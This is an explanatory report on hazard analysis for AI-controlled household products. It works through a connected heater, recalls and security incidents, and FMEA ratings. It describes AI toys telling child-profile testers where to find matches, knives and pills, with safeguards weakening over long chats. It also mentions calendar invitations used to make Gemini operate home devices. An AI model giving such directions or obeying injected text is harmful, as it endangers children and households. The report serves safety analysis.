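# Hazard analysis for household products controlled by AI agents

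## The products, their layers and the terms of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of engineering that works out, before a product reaches anyone's home, how it could injure people or damage property and what would prevent that. Manufacturers have done it for heaters, kettles and mowers for decades, often assuming that a person stands near the appliance and presses the switch. That assumption is now less reliable, because a household agent, an AI system that interprets requests and sends commands to devices in a home, can turn the appliance on while the owner is at work. Most such agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, including commands that other software can carry out.

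### What is on sale in late 2026

The largest group by number is ordinary appliances that a general household agent can command, such as lamps, locks, thermostats, plugs and heaters. These appliances need no intelligence of their own. Amazon (2025), on a page last updated in July 2026, counted more than 600 million Alexa devices and described how Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, controls products from Philips Hue, Roborock and others. By that October, according to Amazon (2026), hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa. Google's counterpart is Gemini for Home, which is replacing the older Google Assistant. The trade publication PPC Land reported 800 million devices connected to Google Home. Amazon's total covers the devices people talk to, while Google's covers the devices an assistant can reach. Neither total gives separate counts for heaters and light bulbs.

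Many households already use voice control habitually. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports that at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ on 28 October 2026, an Amazon manager said Alexa had performed more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan over the past year. Because Alexa+ had only just arrived there, the figure reflects the habit of voice control, not the use of language models.

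An appliance can join this group long after its sale. In *Gemini for Home*, Google announced Gemini features for devices that manufacturers had already connected, and its *Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists every Google Home and Nest speaker and display since 2016 as compatible. A heater from 2019 may therefore take its commands from a language model in 2026 without any change to the heater or its safety documents. The software that sends the commands also keeps changing. In November 2026 Google fixed bugs that affected follow-up commands and the stopping of media playback, as Keverenge reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (2026). A failed stop command does little harm when a device is playing a song, but it could be dangerous when the device is a heater.

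Robot vacuum cleaners and mowers can carry their own learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes more from training on examples than from rules a programmer wrote. The model helps the machine recognise obstacles and choose a route. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) put shipments of cleaning robots at 32.72 million for 2025, up 20.1 percent. For the second quarter of 2026, 中金在线's *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026) gives IDC's count as about 11.2 million: 7.885 million vacuums, 1.533 million pool cleaners, 939,000 mowers and 847,000 window cleaners. Mower shipments had grown by 59.7 percent in a year, and 84.2 percent of the mowers needed no boundary wire. Those mowers rely on navigation software instead of a wire in the ground to keep their blades on the grass.

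IDC sorts these machines by task, so its totals are an upper limit on the number that contain a learned model. An "AI" label doesn't reliably show that a product contains one. *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), which the consultancy CSES wrote for the UK's product safety office, found that marketers used "AI" as a buzzword for anything from quite simple algorithms to complex learned models.

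General-purpose home robots are far rarer. The best-known one on sale is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. It costs about $20,000, and a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas judged in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, November 2026) still described humanoids that tidy the home as prototypes.

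Humanoid sales are growing fast, but few of the robots go to homes. Shipments of all humanoids rose from about 2,500 in 2024 (Rachman and colleagues) to more than 13,000 in 2025 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026). For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 and assigned over 70 percent to industrial and commercial use. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported more than 22,000, with over 60 percent for entertainment, performance, data production and research. The two probably classify similar machines differently, since a robot hired to dance at a shop opening is both commercial and entertainment. Counterpoint's other categories (service and guidance, manufacturing, logistics) account for about another 37 percent, which leaves at most about 3 percent, or some 660 machines, for all other uses, including homes. Physical risk from AI in the home in 2026 therefore comes mostly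 from cheap appliances that a third party's AI model can switch on.

### One heater and its five layers

A portable electric heater is a good example because it is simple, common and able to start a fire. The heater described here is imaginary. Its parts fall into five layers, and the last column of the table gives a condition for each layer that is tolerable by itself.

| Layer | What the example contains | A condition tolerable by itself |
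|---|---|---|
| Model | A household agent in its provider's cloud, with access to the owner's email and calendar; it can switch the heater on or off, set a target temperature and schedule both | Heating starts half an hour before anyone needs it |
| Network and cloud | The agent provider's servers, the heater maker's servers, the home router, the heater's Wi-Fi module | An "off" command arrives two minutes late |
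| Embedded controls | A microcontroller with its firmware, a room-air temperature sensor, a relay, a thermal cut-out, a tip-over switch | The heater keeps following its last command when Wi-Fi drops |
| Actuators | One 1,500 W heating element on a 120 V supply, either fully on or off | The element runs in an empty room |
| Materials | Metal grille, plastic casing, insulation, power cord | The grille gets too hot to touch |

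The thermal cut-out and the tip-over switch are protective devices, meaning they prevent harm independently of normal control. Both are in series with the element, so either can break the circuit without the firmware. The cut-out opens when the temperature at its own position, near the top of the casing, passes a fixed limit, and it stays open until the owner unplugs the heater and lets it cool. The tip-over switch opens when the heater leaves the upright position. Neither sends a signal to the microcontroller, and the heater has no current sensor, so an "on" report means only that the microcontroller has signalled the relay to close. The firmware accepts a remote "on" command at any hour and cycles the element to hold the target temperature until it receives an "off" command, with no maximum running time.

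Suppose that at 8:00 the owner, in the kitchen, asks for the study to be warm for a 9:00 call. A speaker picks up the request, speech-recognition software turns it into text, and the model receives the text with a list of the home's devices and their reported states. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and gives its values. In this case, the call sets the study heater to turn on at 8:30 with a target of 21 °C. Alexa+ groups its functions into "experts", Amazon's term for bundles of programming interfaces and instructions for one type of task. The same request may produce different tool calls on different occasions. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, says that he often gets different outputs for the same prompt and that this should not happen in safety-critical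 applications.

From here on the message is ordinary network traffic. A server checks that this account may control this heater, holds the command until 8:30 and sends it on. The command can travel from the agent provider's cloud to the heater maker's cloud, or through a hub in the house using Matter, the industry standard for communication between home devices. The Echo Dot that Amazon released in October 2026 has such a hub inside. Scheduling, such as holding a command until 8:30, was the hardest category of task when *SimuHome*, by Seo, Yang and colleagues, tested 18 agents in a simulated Matter home where each action changes temperature and humidity over time.

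At 8:30 the router sends the command by radio to the heater's Wi-Fi module, which passes it to the microcontroller, a small computer on the heater's circuit board. The microcontroller's firmware checks that 21 °C is within the permitted range, reads 16 °C from the air sensor and applies a few volts to the relay. The relay's contacts close, and 12.5 amperes (1,500 W divided by 120 V) flow through the heating element.

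The rest is physics. While the current flows, the element turns 1,500 joules of electrical energy into heat every second, whatever stands in front of it. The grille warms until heat leaves as fast as it arrives, which happens roughly when

P = G × (T_grille − T_room)

where P is the power and G measures how easily heat escapes. Take G as 15 watts per degree in open air, a number invented for the sum, and the grille settles 100 °C above the room. A towel that cuts G to 5 would push the difference to 300 °C, hot enough to char cotton, unless something interrupts the current first. The towel is no part of the product. It belongs to the surroundings, and the analysis has to allow for it anyway.

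### What the agent can and cannot sense

The agent receives the owner's words, the time, the email and calendar, and four facts from the heater: whether it is online, its target temperature, the room-air temperature, and whether the microcontroller has signalled the relay to close. It has to infer everything else. If the room stays at 16 °C after an hour of "on", the cut-out may have opened, or somebody may have opened a window. A calendar entry for a nine o'clock call does not show that the owner will take it in the study. The agent has no reading of the grille's temperature and cannot detect a towel, a child or an overloaded extension cord. It also cannot tell whether the owner has since carried the "study heater" into a bedroom.

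Some real agents have more information than the one in the example. Amazon sells an Echo Studio speaker with a camera, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a system that combines signals from many sensors and can, for instance, warn that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. A camera in the study might show the towel if it faced the heater and something prompted the model to check. The example omits a camera because most rooms do not have one.

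Access to email goes only slightly beyond what current products offer. Amazon invites customers to forward messages from their children's school to Alexa+ and have it add early dismissals to the calendar. The example agent reads the inbox directly, so anyone who knows the owner's email address can send text that the model will read.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to property. CSES also counted immaterial harms, such as the effect on older people of losing human contact, but the analysis of a heater deals with physical harm. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the hot grille. A *hazardous situation* is one in which a person or property is exposed to the hazard, such as when the towel hangs on the grille or a toddler can reach it. A hot grille in an empty room is still a hazard, even though nothing is exposed to it.

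*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and neither is enough to determine it alone. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time will still make 100 mistakes a day. The risk is small if all 100 are dropped socks, but not if one is a spilled pan of boiling water.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands, uses "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surroundings. For the heater, that might be "the grille is hot enough to ignite fabric while nobody is watching". The towel is then part of the worst-case surroundings, not the hazard. People who move between methods regularly confuse the two senses, and a list of hazards from one method needs revision before it can be used in the other.

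A *failure* occurs when a part stops doing what its designer specified. *Foreseeable misuse* is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as drying a towel on a heater. The *safe state* is the condition a product should enter when something goes wrong. For the heater, this means switching the element off, which is easy to specify and nearly always right. For some other products, cutting the power can be dangerous. A two-legged robot that does so on the stairs falls down them, and falls are among the problems in the research that *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews.

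### Harm when every part works

The example heater can keep heating after an "off" command because a part has failed. After years of switching, the relay's contacts can weld together. When the agent then sends "off", the firmware removes the voltage from the relay, but current still flows, and the heater reports "off" while it heats. An engineer who goes through the parts list asking how each part could break will find this failure. If the casing overheats, the cut-out opens and the heater reaches its safe state.

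On the other morning, nothing is broken. The owner hung a damp towel over one side of the cold heater the night before and left early to take the nine o'clock call at the office. The agent, going by the calendar, starts the heater at 8:30. The tool call is correct, the servers deliver it on time, the firmware confirms that the temperature is permitted, and the relay closes. Air still moves past the cut-out at the top of the casing, so the temperature there stays under the limit while the temperature under the towel rises above it. The towel dries, chars and catches fire, and somebody asleep in the next room breathes the smoke.

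Each part met its specification, but an unwritten safeguard is gone. A person who walks up to a heater to switch it on will usually notice the towel. This is a cross-layer failure, meaning harm that needs conditions in two or more layers, where each condition may be tolerable alone. The name is slightly awkward because no part has to fail in the strict sense.

It is also easy for specialists to miss. Most of the 121 studies of humanoid safety in Sárosi's review concentrate on physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards. Sárosi calls for more work that crosses those domains. Heaters have a much older safety tradition than humanoids, but the work is divided in a similar way. The engineer who places the cut-out probably works for a different company from the engineer who writes the agent's calendar function.

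### What a hazard analysis produces

A hazard analysis produces a document that lists the hazards, the ways each could lead to harm, the design measures against them, and the tests meant to confirm that those measures work. Some methods add ratings for severity and likelihood. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts and how they fail, while STPA starts from the commands and when they would be unsafe. Designers turn the entries into requirements, for example that the firmware must end remote heating after two hours, and test engineers turn the requirements into tests. Test laboratories and regulators may read the document to judge whether the maker's analysis is thorough enough, and investigators go back to it after an accident. Analysts have to anticipate hazards because they cannot count on accident records to reveal them. In 2021 CSES found little evidence of actual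 harm from AI consumer products, and one explanation it offered was that it is hard to tell what part the AI system played when something goes wrong.

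## What connected-device incidents show about combined failures

The accident record is still short, but it has grown since CSES found so little in 2021, and an analyst should read it before writing down any hazards. It is useful because real incidents show which ordinary conditions occurred together, and people are bad at imagining such combinations. For each incident, the analyst looks for the number of units, the injuries, the layers involved and the fix. The fix is often the most informative, because a company that sends out a software update has probably found a different kind of problem from one that tells customers to cut the power cord.

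### Heaters recalled over their wireless controls

Six smart heater models sold as Govee and GoveeLife are the nearest real counterpart to the example heater. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced their recall on 7 November 2024. According to CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024), the recall covered about 512,500 heaters in the United States and 48,600 in Canada. The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. Health Canada's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters recalled due to fire hazard* lists 106 of the reports, and the burn, in the United States and the other seven reports in Canada.

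That is about one report for every 5,000 heaters sold and one fire for every 80,000. Both rates are probably too low, since an owner whose heater scorches the carpet may throw it away without reporting it.

In its one-sentence explanation of the cause, CPSC reported that tests showed the heaters did not comply with UL 1278, a voluntary US safety standard for electric heaters, "posing an overheating and fire risk from wireless control features". CPSC named no faulty part or software bug, so at least two explanations fit. The wireless controls may have worked as Govee intended and let people start a heater in a room they could not see, which is how the towel fire begins. That would be a cross-layer failure. Or the radio module or its firmware may have had a defect that kept the element on when it should have been off, which would be a fairly ordinary fault. CPSC also did not attribute the 113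 reports to the wireless controls, and some of those heaters may have overheated after their owners switched them on by hand.

The remedy is only weak evidence of what went wrong. Govee offered a refund to owners who unplugged the heater, cut its cord and sent in a photograph of the result. A firmware update that disabled remote starting would presumably have been cheaper, if it had been enough. The heaters may have needed different hardware, or Govee may not have wanted to rely on owners connecting half a million heaters to the internet for an update.

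The recall is useful for analysing the example heater, even without the cause, because the heater accepts a remote "on" command at any hour. Remote control needs its own entries in the hazard analysis, even if the heating element, cut-out and firmware have each passed their tests.

### Beds that stayed hot when the cloud failed

Eight Sleep's Pod is a mattress cover with water running through it. As Fortune (2026) describes it, a hub beside the bed pumps heated or cooled water through tubing, sensors track the sleeper's heart rate, breathing and movement, and an AI model adjusts the temperature through the night. The model runs on remote servers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, so every automatic adjustment depends on an internet connection.

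On 20 October 2025 that connection failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two processes finish in an unlucky order. The processes updated DNS records, which computers use to turn a name into a network address. The first process checked that its update was newer than the last one applied, then ran into long delays. During the delay, the second process applied a much newer update. The first process, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new records with old ones. The second process deleted those old records as part of a clean-up, which left a major database service with no address. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

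The same weakness can occur in a heater's schedule. The example agent decides at 8:00 to heat the study, and the server sends the command at 8:30 without checking whether heating it is still a good idea.

The outage began at 2:48 a.m. US Eastern time, when many Pod owners were asleep. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds stayed at full heat, others got stuck in a sitting position, and one woman unplugged hers. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes a customer who said one side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. BNN Bloomberg gives no number of affected beds and mentions no injuries.

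The Pod's normal range is 55 to 110 °F, according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage*, so a limit set at the top of that range would not have stopped the bed from heating to 110 °F. It is less clear why the bed was so hot. If beds stayed stuck at their previous settings, as the AI Incident Database reports, a temperature meant for a short part of the night could have lasted until morning. The customer's account suggests instead that the setting changed during the outage. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes the repair in detail but does not establish which account is correct.

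On the first account, three conditions combined, each tolerable on its own. Cloud services sometimes go down for a few hours. Holding a bed's temperature through a brief Wi-Fi dropout is sensible, and customers buy the bed for the warm water under them. A healthy adult who wakes up too hot can get out of bed, but someone who is heavily sedated or cannot move may have to stay there.

Eight Sleep started shipping a fix the next day. Its Backup Mode lets the phone app control the bed directly over Bluetooth. It starts automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but in a cloud outage Eight Sleep's staff have to enable it. The app can then switch the bed off, change its temperature and lay it flat. The model stops making adjustments, and a bed that was off when the outage began will not start on schedule. Backup Mode restores control to anyone who is awake with a phone within reach. It may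 change little for a person who sleeps through the outage, because Eight Sleep does not list any automatic reduction in temperature for a bed that is already heating.

The example heater also keeps following its last command when the Wi-Fi drops. An analyst who had read about the Pod would ask how long the heater should be allowed to do this without a connection.

Of the incidents here, this one is the closest to a case where a learned controller heats something with no attacker involved. But according to the reports, a lost connection is a more likely cause than a bad choice by the model.

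### One flaw and thousands of machines

Two incidents in 2026 showed how a shared server or password can expose every unit of a product at once, whereas most household accidents affect one home at a time.

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum that costs about $2,000, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted a security token, a piece of data that proves ownership. The servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

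Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reported that a man could see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and view maps of their owners' homes. TechRadar reported that he could also control the machines. A social media post reproduced by Popular Science put the number of vacuums above 10,000.

DJI said in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the flaw in an internal review in late January, before two researchers independently reported it. DJI fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February, which required nothing from owners, and found no evidence that anyone had misused customer data. The flaw also affected some of DJI's power stations, which are large portable batteries. DJI noted that the Romo held three security certifications but did not make clear whether it had earned them before or after the flaw appeared.

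Only the network layer was defective here, and a stranger driving a vacuum cleaner can do limited physical damage. The same flaw would be much more dangerous in heaters. If one heater in 1,000 has cloth against its grille at any moment (an invented figure), someone who remotely starts a single heater will almost certainly not cause a fire, but someone who starts 7,000 should expect about seven to be heating cloth. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards, or affects many units, at once.

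The second incident involved Yarbo, which makes yard robots that can mow, blow snow or pull a trailer, depending on the attachment. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris published a way to take over any of them. Kaspersky's *Yarbo’s robot mower* (2026) explains the steps. Each robot stayed connected to the company's servers, and technicians could use that connection to log in as "root", the account with complete control of the robot's computer. The root password was the same on every robot, and Makris found it in the firmware. He then needed only a robot's serial number to reach it, and the serial numbers followed a predictable pattern.

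Owners could do little about this. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, recorded the problems in a public catalogue of software flaws. *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) covers the shared credentials, which owners could not change or remove. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes a hidden remote access route that survived a factory reset, and *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) reports that the robot accepted control messages from any device on the same network without a login. A technically skilled owner might still have managed to change the root password, but the next firmware update, the usual way to repair a connected product, restored the old one, as Information Age reported.

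Makris's map showed more than 11,000 robots in over 30 countries, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers*. Kaspersky reports that he was tracking 6,000 when he published. The counts may differ because they were taken at different times, or because one included only robots that were online.

To demonstrate the danger, Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, lay down on a lawn in upstate New York while Makris, in Germany, drove a Yarbo towards him. The machine's blades were stopped, but it weighed over 100 kg and backed into Hollister before Makris halted it. Hollister was unhurt.

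At a company demonstration, Consumer Reports had seen the robot stop just short of a representative's foot when he put it in the robot's path, and announce an obstacle. Touching its bumpers also made it pause and steer around the obstacle. Kaspersky nevertheless concluded from the lawn test that the robot had no hard-wired protection against collisions. The difference may arise because obstacle avoidance is part of the automatic driving software and does not apply to a remote operator's commands, or because it works less well in reverse. In either case, a tester who tried only normal forward mowing would have recorded a pass.

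More seriously, Makris said that someone with root access could override the robot's physical emergency stop button and start the machine again. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) also lists re-arming the mower after a stop among the things an attacker could do. The lawn test did not depend on this ability, so the main evidence for it is Makris's own account. If he is right, the stop was not a protective device in the strict sense, because it did not work independently of normal control. The example heater's cut-out does qualify, because the firmware cannot override it.

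In a statement on 8 May, Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, accepted the core findings as accurate and said the company had temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the root passwords (Yarbo, 2026). Yarbo announced in its first progress update that it had withdrawn the old shared credentials for remote access. In a second-phase update, it gave every robot its own certificate and let people command only machines they own or have permission to use. Malwarebytes criticised the company for keeping a remote access route at all, and Kaspersky later reported that owners would have to opt in to it.

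The fixes that Yarbo listed all concern access rather than the emergency stop, so anyone who finds another way in may be able to restart the blades after somebody has pressed the stop button. An attacker may not need to break in if the product reads messages from outside. Researchers have used calendar invitations to make Gemini operate devices in a home.

### A smoke alarm that mistook movement for a command

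The oldest of these incidents involved neither a language model nor an attacker. Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, had a feature called Nest Wave that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm. This was convenient when burnt toast caused the smoke, but in a real fire the alarm could register the movement of people nearby as a wave and fail to sound immediately.

According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), the recall of 21 May 2014 covered about 440,000 alarms. The feature behind the recall was on by default. According to AP's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014), Nest had no reports of incidents, injuries or damage, and had stopped selling the alarms the month before, after recognising the problem. An automatic update disabled the feature, but owners of alarms that were not connected to the internet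 had to connect them first. The repair therefore depended on a network connection, which is also what exposed the Romo and the Yarbo to strangers.

Like the towel fire, this hazard could arise without a broken part. The sensor detected movement and the software responded as its designers intended. The hazard came from the embedded controls combined with the behaviour of frightened people, who are part of the surroundings. It also affected a device meant to limit the harm from other hazards. If the example heater sets a towel alight, the person asleep in the next room depends on the smoke alarm.

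The absence of injury reports was weak evidence that the alarm was safe. Suppose that the 440,000 alarms hung in 200,000 homes for an average of four months, and that one home in 400 has a fire each year. These are invented figures, but they give

200,000 × (1/400) × (4/12) ≈ 167 fires.

If movement delayed the alarm in one fire out of 100, there would have been one or two delays in all. Someone would have had to notice the delay during a fire and report it to Nest. The company could easily have received no reports even if the fault was real and potentially deadly. A lack of reports is therefore a poor reason to remove a hazard from the list, although an analyst can use an incident record to add one.

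### Toys whose only output is speech

Some AI products with no motor or heating element can still contribute to a burn. For *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), researchers at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund talked to four toys containing AI chatbots. Some of the toys suggested where a child could find matches or knives.

The toy Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, told the testers where to find matches and plastic bags. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, also told them where to find knives and pills, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. When Kumma explained how to light a match, it began with "safety first, little buddy" and said that matches are for grown-ups, according to an account in the AI Incident Database that includes part of the answer.

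According to that account, the toys' safeguards also weakened over conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour. A tester who asks each toy one question about matches and moves on after a refusal would miss this problem, which children could encounter because they play for longer.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy later changed the toy after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025). The conversations were tests, and these accounts describe no injured child and don't give the number of Kumma bears in homes.

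These toys speak the model's output through a loudspeaker, and the child carries out any physical action. This leaves the designer few ways to prevent harm in hardware when the model gives dangerous advice. A thermal cut-out can stop a heater after a bad command, but a teddy bear has no comparable part that can distinguish dangerous advice from harmless speech. The closest equivalent is a locked drawer that keeps dangerous objects away from the child, which the toymaker does not control.

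The example agent also answers the owner's questions. If the owner asks whether a damp towel can stay on the heater overnight and the agent says yes, it has contributed to the fire before sending any command. An analysis that covers only tool calls would miss this advice.

### The incidents by layer

The table shows what each layer contributed. A dash means the published accounts describe no contribution from that layer, and "unknown" means they do not make clear whether it contributed.

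| Incident and reported harm | Model | Network and cloud | Embedded controls | Actuators | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govee heaters, 2024: seven fires, one minor burn | – | Wireless control | Unknown | Heating element | Unknown |
| Eight Sleep beds, 2025: heat and lost sleep | Out of reach | AWS outage | Probably held the last setting | Water heating, motorised base | – |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 2026: no known misuse | – | One token accepted for thousands of vacuums | Obeyed the server | Wheels | – |
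| Yarbo mowers, 2026: none | – | Remote login open to outsiders | Shared password; stop reportedly reversible | Drive motors, blades | Body of over 100 kg |
| Nest Protect alarms, 2014: none | – | – | Took movement for a command to be silent | Alarm sounder | – |
| AI toys, 2025: none in tests | Told testers where to find dangerous objects | – | – | Loudspeaker | – |

The model column is almost empty because only the toys' models produced a dangerous output. The toys could not act on that output. None of the six incidents is like the towel fire, in which a model makes a reasonable decision and a working appliance carries it out.

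### What the record cannot show

That gap may be due more to timing than to safety. Household agents built on language models are new, so there has been little time for the unlucky combinations to occur and even less to investigate them. An agent may also leave no trace at the scene. A fire investigator who finds a heater and the remains of a towel will recognize a familiar kind of accident. The record of what started the heater is on servers belonging to one or two companies, and the investigator has to know to ask for it. Some fires that agents helped to cause could already be in the statistics as ordinary heater fires.

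Demonstrations also outnumber injuries. Outsiders exposed the problems in the mowers and the toys by testing them, and Azdoufal came across the Romo flaw while tinkering with his own vacuum. The only bodily injury reported across the six incidents is a minor burn. Demonstrations show that a failure can happen, but they give almost no idea of how often it will. They also favour failures that a skilled person can show on camera, so a mower rolling towards a reporter gets more attention than a heater running in an empty study.

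Recall notices vary in how much they explain. CPSC described the Nest problem well enough for another manufacturer to check its own alarms for it. The Govee notice has only the phrase about wireless control features, which doesn't tell a competitor what to change. Regulators write these notices mainly to get people to stop using a product, so a software cause is easy to leave out.

Incident databases bring together cases that an analyst might otherwise miss, but their labels need checking. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) classes the demonstration as having led directly to harm. Its AI-generated explanation also misidentifies the person lying in the mower's path as the researcher, when it was the reporter. Malwarebytes made the same mistake. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* also records actual harm,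 which is defensible if unauthorised access to a camera counts, although DJI found no misuse of the data. An automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database labelled AI as the main cause of the Eight Sleep outage, although AWS had traced it to its DNS software. Because these entries describe a staged test, a privacy flaw and a cloud failure, counting them would inflate an estimate of how often AI causes physical harm at home.

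## Failure mode and effects analysis, worked on a connected heater

An engineer can begin a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) without any accident record, because the analysis starts from the product's parts list. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military standard and its introduction to the car industry to Ford in the 1970s. For years, car suppliers had to satisfy one manual for North American customers and another for German ones. The trade bodies behind those manuals, AIAG and VDA, then wrote a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) released in June of that year. The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (VDA QMC, 2023) divides the work into seven steps: planning, structure, functions, failures, risk, improvements and documentation.

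### From a parts list to a worksheet

The example heater's relay illustrates the central steps. The team first writes down the part's function, which is to connect the heating element to the supply when the firmware applies a voltage and disconnect it when the firmware removes the voltage. The team then lists the failure modes, which are the ways the part can stop doing this. The trade magazine Quality Digest lists some general types that help a team find them: lost, degraded, intermittent, partial and unintended function. One failure mode of the relay is "contacts stay closed". The cause, one level down, is worn contacts, and the effect, one level up, is that the element keeps heating. The team then notes any existing controls that prevent the cause or detect the failure.

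Three ratings from 1 to 10 follow. Severity runs from an effect nobody notices (1) to danger to a person without warning (10). Occurrence describes how often the cause arises. In an AIAG table that iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces, a 2 means 1 in 150,000, a 5 means 1 in 400 and a 10 means 1 in 2. Detection runs the other way from what most people expect, with 1 for a failure that the controls will almost certainly catch and 10 for one they will almost certainly miss. The team multiplies the three into a risk priority number, or RPN:

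RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works through the rows from highest to lowest. Some customers also require action on every row above a threshold, often 100.

The worksheet below has six rows for the heater. All the ratings are invented. The last column is for a newer ranking method described later.

| Part and layer | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Existing control | S × O × D | Action priority |
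|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent (model) | Starts the heater in an empty room, because the calendar shows a call | Wasted electricity; the cut-out stops any overheating | Owner can check the "on" status | 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 | Low |
| Wi-Fi module (network and cloud) | Misses the "off" command, because of radio interference | Room stays at 21 °C for hours | Heater shows as offline | 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 | Low |
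| Relay (embedded controls) | Contacts stay closed, because of wear | Element ignores "off"; the cut-out stops any overheating | Endurance test on samples | 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 | Medium |
| Thermal cut-out (embedded controls) | Contacts weld shut, because of poor plating | Overheating continues and may start a fire | Factory test | 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 | Low |
| Heating element (actuators) | Coil sags, because a support cracks | Hot spot scorches the casing | Drop test on samples | 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 | Low |
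| Power cord (materials) | Insulation splits, because of bending | Electric shock | Bending test on samples | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 | Low |

Only the relay row has an RPN above 100. The team rated detection at 7 because the heater would still report "off". A cheap current sensor might lower detection to 2 and the RPN to 48. FMEA is good at finding failures like this, where one part breaks in a way the rest of the product cannot detect.

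### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The agent's row scores 90 and the cut-out's scores 72, so a team short of time would deal with wasted electricity before the part that prevents fires.

The ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, and Quality Digest points out that multiplication needs such distances to make sense. On the occurrence scale, for example, going from 2 to 5 makes a failure 375 times as frequent (150,000 divided by 400) but multiplies the RPN by only 2.5.

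*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes the consequences. The scale has large gaps because 88 percent of the values between 1 and 1,000 can never occur, including every value between 900 and 1,000. Other values can come from many combinations of ratings. The cut-out's 72 can come from 24, including 3 × 4 × 6, so the agent's row would have tied with it if the team had rated occurrence at 4 instead of 5. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 when they are both 1.

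People who use the method already know about these problems. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called it "seriously flawed" from a technical perspective, and AIAG (2008) suggested that teams should not rely mainly on the RPN to assess risk. Ciani and colleagues describe a simple alternative from the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, which is to add the ratings when their scales are logarithmic. Adding gives the cut-out 15 and the agent 14, which reverses their order. But as many as 75 combinations of ratings can share one sum. Ciani and colleagues concluded that none of the alternatives they compared fixes every problem without creating another.

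Instead of multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings, the joint AIAG and VDA handbook uses an action-priority table. The table assigns High, Medium or Low to each combination of rating ranges, with most weight on severity and least on detection. For a High, the team must improve the design or record a strong reason for leaving it alone. For a Medium, the team should do one or the other, and a Low requires no action. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used FMEA standard, introduced the same method.

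Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to test how much work the change would save. An RPN threshold of 100 required action on 5,141 of them, while 3,199 had a High priority. Including Medium priorities raised the second total to roughly the same level as the first. The simulation made every rating equally common, which is not true of any real product, so the proportions are a rough guide at best.

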